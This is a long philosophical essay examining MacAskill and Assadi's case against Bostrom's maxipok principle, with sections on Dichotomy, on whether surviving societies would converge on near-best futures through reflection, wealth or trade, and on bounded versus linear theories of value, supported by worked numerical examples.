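The strong world government described earlier would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make civilisation permanently 5% less valuable, for a net loss of 0.04. Someone following maxipok would still support it, and MacAskill and Assadi use the case to show that the rule can lead people to do harm as well as miss opportunities.

Most people would consider a civilisation worth 95% of what it could have been a very good future, so the example doesn't depend on futures of middling value. The world government isn't worth it because it guarantees a 5% loss to prevent a catastrophe that was unlikely anyway.

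The trade would look better if the initial chance of survival were lower. Expected value is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of survival, so giving up some of that value for a higher chance raises expected value only if the chance rises by a larger proportion than the value falls. Going from 99% to 100% is a rise of about 1%, too small to make up for a 5% loss of value. Going from 10% to 11% is a rise of 10%, which more than makes up for it. With a gain of one percentage point and a loss of 5%, the break-even point is an initial chance of 19%. Maxipok is therefore less likely to mislead someone who thinks catastrophe is probable.

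The result also depends on how long the loss and the danger last. If the authoritarian controls affected less than a fifth of the future's value, the loss would be less than 0.01, and the world government would be worth having. It would also be worth having if it could permanently end a 1% risk that would otherwise return every century, because without it the chance of survival would fall below 95% after just over five centuries. In practice, a government considering such powers would probably face a continuing danger rather than a single dangerous century.

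The case refutes the idea that reducing existential risk always makes the future better in expectation. It does not show how often the two aims conflict, which depends partly on whether MacAskill and Assadi are right to reject Dichotomy. They doubt that surviving societies would converge on a near-best future, that value has a low upper limit, and that the best uses of resources make all others nearly worthless by comparison. They also deny that the effects of everything short of a catastrophe would fade in the long run.

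### Judging a rule of thumb

MacAskill and Assadi (2026) summarised their case on the EA Forum in *Against Maxipok*, and some readers objected to how it treated Bostrom's principle. Cotton-Barratt made the most detailed objections, which appear in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He said that calling maxipok "false" was a type error, because any heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics the same people could have used. Bostrom had called maxipok at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion".

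A single high-stakes exception can refute the precise claim in *Beyond Existential Risk*, but a rule of thumb can have many exceptions and still be useful. Cotton-Barratt was unsure whether he would have accepted the precise claim even when he broadly agreed with maxipok. Before giving up the heuristic, he would have wanted practical guidance for finding better actions, not only an argument that they exist.

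As an alternative to maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi suggest that longtermists work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Cotton-Barratt replied that they had not directly argued that people would do better by following their suggestions than by following maxipok. He felt that they had argued fairly convincingly against a very strong claim and then made a recommendation that the argument did not support. He objected less to the full article than to the forum summary, because in the article they say openly that they are replacing Bostrom's principle with a more precise one.

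This is a good defence of maxipok as a heuristic, but it doesn't show that maxipok is the best one. Cotton-Barratt himself rejects what he calls strong maxipok, the view that nearly everyone who wants to do good impartially should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle. He had argued against that view even while roughly accepting Dichotomy, because other heuristics may be more effective. For example, people who aim to build trustworthy institutions may reduce existential risk more than people who try to estimate how each action affects that risk.

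A heuristic also has to be usable, and a reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, the newsletter version of the summary, complained that maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. Some people want to stop or slow AI development, while others want to continue, hoping to solve alignment before less careful developers build a dangerous system. The reader thought that if we don't know which is safer, most other discussion is meaningless.

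That goes too far, because people who disagree about AI can still agree that better defences against engineered pandemics reduce risk. The complaint also applies at least as strongly to work on the quality of the future, where people need to know both what their actions will cause and which results would be better. But it does count against maxipok's apparent simplicity, which is one of its attractions, because two people who follow the same rule can support opposite policies on AI.

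Maxipok needs only a small change to handle the world-government case. People could look for ways to reduce existential risk, then check whether any of them would permanently make the surviving future worse. This check would flag the harsh security programme and the world government. But it would not lead anyone to choose the constitutional reform, which would still rank below the biosecurity programme because it reduces risk by less. Missed opportunities are therefore a harder problem for defenders of maxipok than harmful recommendations.

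### A weaker form of Dichotomy

Cotton-Barratt also found the strong form of Dichotomy implausible, and guessed that Bostrom would not have endorsed it. Cotton-Barratt was more sympathetic to a weaker claim about lock-ins, which are events after which some feature of the long-term future is far less open than before. The claim concerns lock-ins that would have predictable effects on the value of the future and would move us away from the best outcomes. It holds that most of these would leave us with less than 10% of the value we would have had without any such lock-in. If so, most of them would be existential catastrophes, and preventing them would already be part of following maxipok.

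Suppose there are ten possible harmful lock-ins, all equally likely and equally easy to prevent. Nine would leave 5% of the future's value and one would leave 50%. Together, the nine would destroy 9 × 0.95 = 8.55 units of value, and the tenth would destroy 0.5. Someone who worked only on the nine catastrophes would address about 94% of the possible loss, which is very good for a simple rule.

But if the milder lock-in were ten times as likely as each of the other nine, it would account for about 37% of the expected loss. If it were also easier to prevent, preventing it could be the best thing to work on. The claim that most harmful lock-ins are catastrophic does not cover how likely or how preventable the remaining ones are. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that would use its half well and one that would not. He thought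 the claim could still be enough to guide many of our actions.

If he is right, maxipok covers much more than extinction and AI takeover. A permanent dictatorship that used the stars for worthless monuments would count as an existential catastrophe, and so might a legal order that left most digital minds without protection. People following maxipok would then work on political power and the rights of digital minds, as MacAskill and Assadi want them to. Much of the practical disagreement would disappear, because this work would count as preventing existential catastrophe.

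Some disagreement would remain, because maxipok still ignores differences in value between futures on the same side of the line. If the line is at 10%, raising a future from 50% to 90% of its potential value doesn't count under maxipok, even though it adds as much value as raising one from 0% to 40%.

### What rivals can agree on

Another commenter on the forum defended maxipok because people with very different values can support it. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. The commenter feared that abandoning maxipok would push people towards "pivotal acts", drastic steps by which one group settles the future for everyone.

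Sharmake argued in *All of Sharmake's Comments + Replies* that most people's values agree more about what to avoid than about what to seek, so "making the future go well" requires ethical assumptions that many people will not accept. Avoiding catastrophe might therefore be an easier goal to share. Sharmake offered this only as an empirical claim. It seems plausible for extinction, since almost nobody wants to die in a pandemic, whatever kind of society they want for their grandchildren.

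But this defence fits badly with the weaker form of Dichotomy, which covers most lasting harms only by counting many political outcomes as catastrophes. Rival governments disagree about those outcomes. One government might regard a world order led by its rival as a permanent disaster, while the rival regards it as the best available future. So maxipok can rest on broad agreement if it concerns extinction, or cover most of the ways the future could go badly, but doing both will be difficult.

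Some work on the quality of the future can also proceed without agreement on what a good future is. For example, *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes that major treaties on digital rights and space resources should lapse unless governments renew them, and that governments should temporarily ban the settlement of space. States with opposed values could each support such measures because they fear what a rival might otherwise make permanent. A state that expected to win a race to settle space would have less reason to agree.

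Maxipok therefore remains a sensible rule for preventing extinction where the precautions have no large, lasting downsides, and particularly where rivals have to cooperate. But Beckstead found no reason in the original argument to think that preventing catastrophe does more good than improving surviving futures, and none of the replies supplies one. Maxipok is close to right if nearly all surviving civilisations end up near the best possible future, because little is then left to improve. Otherwise, someone who follows it may overlook most of the value still at stake after civilisation survives.

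## Whether surviving societies would converge on near-best futures

Bostrom has remarked that sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course, which would leave little to improve. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean, for example, that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90% of it. They compare the idea to a planet's gravity. An object either comes close enough to go into orbit or hit the planet, or stays far enough away to escape.

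An immortal dictator, such as an uploaded human who controls the whole world, is a hard case for convergence. Without rivals, the dictator faces no competition that would push society in a particular direction, so the future depends mainly on what the dictator wants. It will be near-best only if the dictator discovers what is good and chooses to bring it about. MacAskill and Assadi find it very implausible that this would always happen. But a surprising number of people who read drafts of Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) thought that even a world dictatorship would have a good chance of producing a very good future.

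Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that few of the likely futures contain most of the achievable value unless people deliberately aim for the best. Their essay is part of the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), which defines a "mostly-great" future as having at least 50% of the value of the best feasible future, and a near-best one as having at least 90%. Even a rare kind of outcome can be likely if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. People might similarly reach a near-best future through moral reflection, great wealth or trade.

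### Reflection

The argument from reflection has five premises:

1. After transformative AI arrives, the people who hold power will have the time and the help to think carefully about what is good.
2. People who think carefully enough will reach the same view, even if they start far apart.
3. That view will be correct.
4. People who reach it will care enough to act on it.
5. No earlier decision or disaster will have put the best futures out of reach.

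Moorhouse and MacAskill largely accept that AI will provide time and help for reflection. They imagine each person running billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. Bostrom once speculated that philosophy progresses slowly because human brains are badly suited to it. AI could also settle many factual questions behind moral disputes, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia.

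It is less clear that careful thinkers would agree. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure matters in itself, can support a new hospital alongside someone who thinks people's lives go well when they get what they want. But with advanced technology, the hedonist might favour turning people into beings who feel constant bliss and hardly want anything, which the other person might consider a disaster. Some agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

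*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a summary of the essay, compares people today to two walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. The walkers are still close together, but if they continue for 100 miles, a small difference in direction will put them far apart. A footnote to the essay models reflection as a random walk on a flat surface, in which the expected distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time, so ten thousand times as much reflection would leave them 100 times as far apart. A reader, OscarD, objected that there was no particular reason to choose two dimensions. Moorhouse agreed, but both thought the walkers would drift apart in higher dimensions too. A more serious problem is that the model leaves out any pull towards the truth, which is what the dispute is about. If good arguments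 keep drawing people back towards one view, the distance between them will eventually stop growing.

Past moral progress gives some hope that societies would converge. Many have abolished slavery and given women more rights, and even most dictatorships now pretend to be democratic. If people changed their minds because they became wiser, they may continue to improve. But Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest other explanations, such as that liberal attitudes help industrial economies to grow, or that countries conform in order to trade and avoid war. These pressures might disappear once human labour has no economic value. We also judge the past by values that are themselves a product of history, so we would probably see progress whatever had happened. The trend itself is uncertain. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), which reports that Western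 countries and others grew further apart over 40 years on matters such as divorce and euthanasia, though they had not checked its methods.

Many reforms came about because the victims of injustice organised and protested. Chickens cannot do that, and digital minds will not if their makers train them to endorse their situation. OscarD suggested that a few people who seek moral truth could still influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse replied that this works only if better moral views are more persuasive, and that bad ideas might spread more easily. OscarD answered that truth-seekers would still push society somewhat in the right direction even if truth and persuasiveness were unrelated. That seems reasonable, but this influence may come too late if the most important decisions become permanent within a few decades.

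In their main argument against convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two accounts of morality. Moral realists believe some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, people who reflect carefully might all discover the same moral facts but might not like what they find. The correct view could seem alien to almost everyone. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people to act on it, those attached to their present aims have a reason to avoid learning the truth. If it doesn't, they could learn the truth and ignore it, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't.

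Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. On one anti-realist view, the best future for a person to promote is the one they would prefer after reflecting in the way they think best. People would then agree only if their reflections happened to lead them to the same preferences. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would need to agree on which experiences contain the most pleasure per unit of energy, including experiences that nobody has had. Some readers replied that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want too. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this confidence to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

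The immortal dictator could resist on either account. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that the dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might arrange never to hear the arguments. A dictator who expected to be persuaded could even commit resources irrevocably to the original plan beforehand. Ordinary people may be reluctant in a milder way. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money on strangers instead, and still buy the present. These examples show that convergence is not inevitable, but not how often people would resist. There is no direct evidence of that, because nobody has ever reflected for long enough.

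### People who want to do what is right

The best reply depends on what motivates people. Someone might want to help chickens whatever they learned about morality, which philosophers call a de re motive. Someone else might help chickens only because they want to do whatever is right, and would stop if they no longer thought helping chickens was right. Philosophers call this a de dicto motive.

A commenter on MacAskill and Assadi's forum summary argued that people with de dicto motives would tend to converge. They are each unsure which moral theory is correct and have seen different evidence. As they share what they know, their probabilities for the theories should move closer together, and so should the futures they try to create. But someone devoted to chickens and someone devoted to cows could share everything they know and still want different things.

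The commenter cited agreement theorems, which give conditions under which rational people cannot keep disagreeing. Robert Aumann proved the best known one in 1976. It concerns two people who start with the same probabilities and then receive different evidence. If their new probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on, those probabilities must be equal.

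Suppose Ana and Ben each start by giving moral theories A and B a 50% probability. Ana hears an argument that favours A by three to one, which raises her probability for A to 75%. Ben hears an independent argument that favours B by two to one, which lowers his probability for A to 33%. If they share the arguments and agree on their strength, the combined evidence favours A by three to two, and both give A a 60% probability.

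But if Ben had started with only a 10% probability for A, the same combined evidence would take him to about 14%, while Ana would still reach 60%. More evidence could close the gap if they agreed on how strongly each argument supported each theory, but moral philosophers often disagree about that. One treats a strong intuition as good evidence against a theory, while another explains it away as a bias. On the anti-realist view above, Ana and Ben are also trying to discover different facts, because each wants to know what he or she would prefer after reflection. They might still learn from each other if their minds are similar.

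Even people who agreed completely could still be wrong. The commenter argues that these people would produce similar futures, whether or not those futures were good. Similarity could still be enough to support maxipok. If every surviving society ended up in the same mediocre condition whatever anyone did, people who cared about the long term should concentrate on survival. MacAskill and Assadi accept that this kind of convergence would also make Dichotomy true. They doubt it would happen, partly because future people could probably understand any evolutionary pressure towards a single kind of society and coordinate to prevent it.

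The reply also applies only to people with de dicto motives, and there may be few of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would be confused by the idea of reflecting on the good as such, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or dislike the conclusions it led them to. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and people could use AI advisers in the same way.

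Moorhouse and MacAskill think their argument weakens the case for the common view that humans would converge with one another but generally not with aliens or AIs. If the target is very narrow, the preferences humans share are too vague to lead everyone to it. Something else would have to draw people there, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, or something in good experiences that convinces whoever has them that they are good. That would probably influence many aliens and AIs too. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend acting mainly as if such broad convergence is possible, chiefly because people's efforts would achieve more if it is, though that doesn't make convergence more likely.

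### Wealth

The argument from wealth starts with motives that most people already have. People get less and less from each extra pound they spend on themselves, but saving a thousandth life does as much good as saving the first. Economists can represent such a person with a quasilinear utility function:

U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral causes. The function f levels off as x grows, while g keeps rising roughly in proportion to y. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the people who make the big decisions after transformative AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. According to this argument, if nearly all of them have even a weak wish to do good, almost all resources will go to moral causes.

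Suppose someone spends x million pounds on themselves and y million on moral causes, with f(x) = 10 ln(x) and g(y) = y. Another million spent on themselves adds about 10/x to their utility, while another million spent on moral causes always adds 1. These amounts are equal when x = 10, so the person spends their first £10 million on themselves and gives away the rest. If their moral preference were a thousand times weaker, so that g(y) = 0.001y, they would start giving only after spending £10 billion on themselves.

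| Wealth | Share given to moral causes | Share given if the moral preference is a thousand times weaker |
|---|---|---|
| £5 million | 0% | 0% |
| £20 million | 50% | 0% |
| £1 billion | 99% | 0% |
| £1 trillion | 99.999% | 99% |

With enough wealth, even a person with the weak moral preference will spend most of their money on moral causes. But this assumes that no selfish desire is linear. Suppose this person also likes to collect galaxies, and each £1 million spent on galaxies adds 0.002 to their utility. They will then spend £5 billion on ordinary personal goods and everything else on galaxies. However rich they become, they will spend nothing on moral causes, because their linear desire for galaxies is slightly stronger than their moral preference.

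Such desires are easy to imagine. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. MacAskill and Assadi add that competition can create unlimited demand even when each person's desire levels off. Someone who wants to be the richest person may lose interest in more money once they are. But if many people want to be the richest, each has to keep trying to get ahead of the others, and together they can use up any amount of wealth.

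People with linear moral desires can also want the wrong thing. Someone might spend a galaxy's resources on temples to a god who doesn't exist, believing that nothing could be better. The formula still holds, since nearly all of that person's wealth goes to y, but the spending may do very little good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill test the argument against the behaviour of today's billionaires. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that income. But they reinvest most of their income, so giving may be between 20% and 50% of what they spend. Some may also plan to give much more later, and none is rich enough to have run out of ways to compete with the others. The figures are therefore only weak evidence against the argument, though they don't support the claim that great wealth reliably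 makes people generous.

Patience might also help altruists. People who care about future generations as much as their own may save more and have more children, so their share of wealth and population may grow over time. But people with other long-term goals, such as building temples a million years from now, can be just as patient. Altruists would also need time to overtake everyone else, and they may not have it if people settle the most important questions soon after advanced AI arrives.

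### Trade

Trade requires much less agreement. Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values may each do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting until one wins everything.

Suppose two equally strong groups compete for 1,000 galaxies. One group wants a pleasant civilisation like common-sense utopia and would get 95% of what it wants from a single galaxy. The other is made up of total utilitarians, who want as many happy lives as possible and value galaxies in proportion to their number. If the groups fight and the winner takes everything, each can expect 50% of what it wants, before counting the damage from the war. If they instead agree that the first group takes one galaxy and the utilitarians take 999, the first group gets 95% of what it wants and the utilitarians get 99.9%.

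Moral trade, in which at least one side acts for moral reasons, can also help a small minority. If most people don't care about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it with little sacrifice, the few who care a great deal could pay them to do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore see trade as the most likely way to get close to the best future. They consider cases in which perhaps as few as one person in a million hold the correct moral view and act on it. Advanced AI could make bargaining easier by finding good deals and enforcing contracts.

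Trade works best when the groups want different resources. If both want as many galaxies as possible, one for happy lives and the other for temples, any galaxy one group gains is lost to the other. They could still benefit if one project served both purposes. For example, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom could create a society that is both blissful and wise. But when each group's ideal use of resources is very specific, a compromise may be little better than an equal split.

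Great wealth could therefore make trade harder. As people satisfy their ordinary desires, more of them will have only linear desires left, and more groups will compete for the same galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in N has altruistic preferences when the bargaining happens, altruists will be about ten in N of the people with approximately linear preferences of any kind. For example, if one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists will be about 1% of the people who want as many galaxies as possible. If everyone in that group is equally rich and trade adds little, altruists will control about 1% of the contested galaxies. A bargain might go better if it is made earlier, while most people still care more about a comfortable life than about distant galaxies and nobody knows what they will want after long reflection.

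Threats could also destroy the gains from trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob is worse off than if Alice had never existed. Suppose groups use 1% of all resources to carry out threats that create the worst possible things, and use the other 99% perfectly. If bad things count as much as good things, the value of the future falls from 100% to 99% − 1% = 98%. If bad things count a hundred times as much, it falls to 99% − 100% = −1%, which is worse than nothing. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose much of their wealth to people who make them.

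Laws against blackmail and extortion could help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that groups with different values would agree on such laws or keep to them. They note that there is very little public writing on such threats, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. If people could prevent these threats, they think trade would probably produce a mostly great future on many moral views. The main exceptions are views on which value keeps rising in proportion to resources.

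People also need to be free to trade. A majority could ban something that only a minority values, even if it is one of the best things anyone could create. Concentrated power is another danger because a small ruling group may not include anyone with good values. OscarD pointed out that a small group drawn at random could also contain an unusually large share of people with good values. Concentration therefore makes the outcome more variable. OscarD added that the added variability is bad in expectation if trade lets people with a small share of power achieve a disproportionate amount, and MacAskill replied that this was the argument he and Moorhouse had meant to make.

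For example, suppose that 1% of people have the correct values. If trade lets them achieve 10% of the possible value, spreading power equally gives an expected value of 10%. A dictator chosen at random has a 1% chance of achieving 100% and otherwise achieves nothing, for an expected value of 1%. Without gains from trade, equal power would also give 1%, so concentrating power would not change the expected value. In practice, people who seize power probably have worse values than people chosen at random, which makes dictatorship look worse in either case.

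### How much convergence maxipok needs

A simple model shows roughly how much convergence maxipok needs. Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a surviving society is worth 1 if it converges on the best future and 0.1 if it doesn't, while a catastrophe is worth 0. If 95% of surviving societies would converge, survival is worth 0.955 on average. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.955 = 0.191 to expected value, while making every surviving society converge would add only 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.036. Following maxipok would then mean working on preventing catastrophe, which is the much larger problem.

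If only 20% would converge, survival is worth 0.28 on average. Removing all risk would add 0.056, but making every surviving society converge would add 0.576, about ten times as much. The two gains are equal when about 78% converge, which makes the average value of survival 0.8, the same as the chance of survival. If civilisation had a 95% chance of surviving, about 94% of surviving societies would have to converge for catastrophe to be the larger problem. So the safer people think we are, the more convergence they need to assume to defend maxipok. They could assume less if improving surviving societies were much harder than preventing catastrophe.

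Nobody has shown that convergence is likely to be anywhere near this strong. MacAskill's best guess is that, if we survive, the future's expected value is 5% to 10% of the value of the best feasible future, leaving aside futures with enormous amounts of suffering. He raised his estimate from below 1% because of the possibility of partial convergence and trade. If no surviving future were worse than nothing, an average of 10% would mean at most about one in nine could be near-best.

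These figures are personal judgements, and someone more confident in moral realism or in de dicto motives could reasonably choose higher ones. But partial success may not produce the sharp division that Dichotomy requires. Another commenter on the forum argued that value depends mostly on whether humanity sets up a thorough process of moral reflection and on what share of resources people then use as it recommends. That share could be 5%, 50% or 95%, and the future's value would rise with it.

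## How widely value varies among futures in which we survive

Surviving societies might get close to the best possible future without ever agreeing about morality, if such a future is easy to reach. A good test case is common-sense utopia, a future with a hundred billion happy and free people. Most people would be delighted with that future. It could be nearly as good as possible or only a tiny fraction as good, depending on one's theory of value, meaning one's view of how much better some outcomes are than others.

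In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value with gambles. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. A future is worth 0.3, for example, if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi share the common-sense intuition that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than a gamble with a 0.1% chance of any better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. They take this to suggest that the utopia has at least a significant fraction of the possible value, but the intuition only implies that it has more than 0.1%. Many people would also refuse the gamble if the chance of the better future were 50%, which would imply that the utopia has more than half of the possible value,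 but they may be thinking partly of themselves and everyone they know.

### Linear and bounded value

On a linear view, twice the resources used in the same way create twice the value. Total utilitarianism is the standard example, at least on the scale of galaxies. If common-sense utopia occupies one star system, and the best feasible future puts an equally good society in each of the roughly 10^22 star systems our descendants could reach, then the utopia has only 10^−22 of the best future's value. Even a society that filled the Milky Way would have only one 20-billionth of that value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. These figures assume that nobody else, such as an alien civilisation, would have put the other stars to good use.

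A linear view can therefore favour extreme gambles. A 0.001% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, has an expected value of 10^−5, which is 10^17 times the value of a guaranteed utopia. Someone who finds this absurd may prefer a bounded view, on which value can approach a limit but never pass it. MacAskill and Assadi write a simple version as

V = f(sum of wellbeing)

The sum covers everyone who ever exists, and f always rises with total wellbeing but has an upper limit. One example is f(W) = W/(W + 1), where W is total wellbeing measured in common-sense utopias. One utopia is worth 1/2, nine are worth 9/10, and no number of them is worth more than 1.

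| Total wellbeing | Linear value | Bounded value |
|---|---|---|
| Half a common-sense utopia | 0.5 × 10^−22 | 0.33 |
| One utopia | 10^−22 | 0.5 |
| Nine utopias | 9 × 10^−22 | 0.9 |
| A utopia in half of all reachable star systems | 0.5 | Almost 1 |
| A utopia in every reachable star system | 1 | Almost 1 |

A civilisation with half of the star systems has achieved only half of what it could on the linear view, but on the bounded view it has almost nothing to gain from the other half. If the limit is this low, nearly every civilisation that spreads to a few dozen stars and does some good there will end up close to the maximum value, while extinction still has a value of 0, as Dichotomy requires.

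Bounded views also avoid the St Petersburg paradox. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. It pays £2 if that happens on the first toss, and the payout doubles with each further toss needed. Each possible outcome adds £1 to the expected payout (1/2 × £2, 1/4 × £4, and so on), so the expected payout is infinite, and someone who maximised expected money would pay any price to play. If value has an upper limit, the rare enormous prizes add very little, and the game is worth only a finite amount.

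### Objections to a low limit

Despite these attractions, MacAskill and Assadi don't think bounded value can support Dichotomy, because the limit would have to fall within a fairly small range. With a million in place of the 1, the formula becomes f(W) = W/(W + 1,000,000), and futures with a thousand, a million and a billion utopias are worth 0.1%, 50% and 99.9% of the limit. Many futures could then have values far from both zero and the limit. But if the limit is so low that past and present lives have already brought the world to 99.9% of it, everything still to come can add only 0.1%, and the long-term future hardly matters. The width of the range depends on how far civilisations spread. If almost every surviving civilisation reached many billions of star systems, even the formula with a million would put almost all of them near the limit.

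If the value of the whole universe has an upper limit, what we should do today also depends on distant populations. The more happy people there were in ancient Egypt, or are now in other galaxies, the closer the universe already is to the limit and the less another happy life adds. Many philosophers find this absurd. They think a choice between two policies should not depend on people whom neither policy affects, a condition called separability.

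Large distant populations also make many theories that don't simply add up the value of each life behave as if they did, as Tarsney and Thomas prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020). One of these is average utilitarianism, which judges a world by its average wellbeing. Suppose ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create a trillion extra people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, the first option gives an average of 2 and the second about 1.5, so average utilitarians prefer to help the existing people.

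If there are also background beings whom neither option affects, with an average wellbeing of 0, Tarsney and Thomas's formula implies that average utilitarians should switch to creating the extra people once there are more than about 3.4 billion of these beings. With a trillion of them, average wellbeing is about 0.02 if the existing people are helped and 0.75 if new ones are created. Earth alone has had trillions of vertebrates at any one time in recent history. The exact result depends on how well those animals live, because as the background population grows, average utilitarianism comes to count a new life as an improvement only if it is better than the background average.

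Something similar happens with a bounded total. Suppose the rest of the universe already contains 10^30 utopias' worth of wellbeing. Under f(W) = W/(W + 1), filling every reachable star system then adds almost exactly 10^22 times as much value as creating one utopia, just as it would on the linear view. Both gains are minute, but the curve is practically straight over the small range we can affect. Someone with this bounded view should therefore act much like someone with a linear view.

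This last argument does not work for every bounded function. Suppose instead that f(W) = 1 − 2^(−W), so that each extra utopia closes half of the remaining gap to the limit. One utopia from us then closes half of the gap and nine close 99.8%, however many happy aliens there are. Distant populations shrink the value that each of our options adds by the same proportion, so the options rank the same as before. But the function has the extreme implication that each further utopia's worth of suffering does twice as much harm as the one before, so suffering in a hundred star systems would be about 10^30 times as bad as suffering in one.

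Bad outcomes cause trouble for bounded views in general. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a common-sense infernotopia, in which the resources of the whole solar system support a huge number of beings who live long lives of excruciating suffering. People could let this happen, or they could build a technology that would probably make the infernotopia ten times as large but might painlessly end civilisation before the suffering begins. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the technology is worth building only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. But on a bounded view that puts the smaller infernotopia 99% of the way to the lower limit on value, a chance just above 1% is enough, which seems far too reckless. It is hard to believe that a hell ten times larger would be less than ten times as bad, even though a utopia's value may grow more slowly than its size.

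If value has an upper limit but no lower limit, futures no longer fall into two clusters. Bad futures can have any value from just below zero to enormously negative, and making one of them less terrible could be the best thing anyone can do. Survival might also be bad in expectation. If common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit, a future that devoted all 10^22 star systems to suffering would be at least 10^22 times as bad as the utopia is good. Any probability of such a future above about one in 10^22 would then outweigh all the good that survival could bring. Someone with this view might conclude that they should promote extinction, the opposite of following maxipok.

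A defender could instead put the limit on the difference that humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this view can reject an option that gives the universe a better chance of reaching every level of value. The view also needs a way to combine good and bad things. Suppose we apply the limit to each separately and subtract, so that value is f(good) − f(bad), with f(W) = W/(W + 1) again. A civilisation that fills all 10^22 star systems but devotes one of them to suffering then gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of what it would get without the suffering.

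If we subtract the bad from the good first and use f(good − bad), small amounts of suffering no longer matter much. But a million galaxies of suffering exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere are worth 0, and adding one utopia around a single star raises this to 0.5, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find very odd. They conclude that a low limit on the difference humanity makes, applied after this subtraction, is the only plausible form of bounded value that makes a mostly-great future easy to reach, and that even this form isn't very plausible.

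Both their case and the case for a low limit rely on intuitions about bizarre situations. Someone who is very sure that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future could be might reasonably accept some strange consequences elsewhere. But that person would also need to explain why bad futures don't spoil the clusters.

### One flaw can be enough

A civilisation could settle every star and still lose most of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe errors that a rich and free society might make without its members noticing. It might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as countries today ban most recreational drugs. It might discount future benefits by 2% a year, so that a benefit a thousand years away counts for less than a hundred-millionth of the same benefit today, and use up its resources early. It might also waste much of a galaxy's potential by misjudging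 what makes a life good, filling it with blissful minds that have no friendship or knowledge when a good life needs both, or with scholars and friends when only bliss matters.

Digital minds show why it can be hard to find an option that is safe on every moral view. If their owners can do what they like with them, the minds may live much worse lives than they could have. But if every digital mind gets a vote, they may soon outnumber human voters and control most of society, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. Population ethics raises a similar problem. On critical-level views, adding a life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some positive level. If that level is 5, a happy but very short digital life with a wellbeing of 1 counts as −4, so creating a trillion such lives would make the world much worse.

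According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, a single error can do so much damage because the value of the future may be a product of several factors rather than a sum. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. Similarly, severe depression can make a person's life go badly even when everything else in it is going well.

Their toy model has five independent factors, each equally likely to have any score between 0 and 1. The average future has a value of about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others has only 0.034. The best feasible future, which they take here to be better than 99.9% of the others, has 0.48. Working through the same model shows how its futures are distributed:

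| Value compared with the best feasible future | Share of futures | Share of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 81% | 27% |
| 10% to 50% | 18% | 56% |
| Above 50% | 1.5% | 16% |

In the model, a mostly-great future is very unlikely unless people aim for one. The model also counts against Dichotomy. Most of its futures are poor compared with the best, but there is no second cluster at the top, and more than half of the expected value comes from futures in the middle, which a division into failures and successes would overlook.

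These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be wise about population and space. If each society had the same score on all five factors, about 13% of futures would be mostly-great instead of 1.5%. Some factors may also substitute for one another, as when a society makes up for less variety with more happiness. Adding the scores would then be a better model than multiplying them, and one low score would do limited harm.

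### How much better the best uses might be

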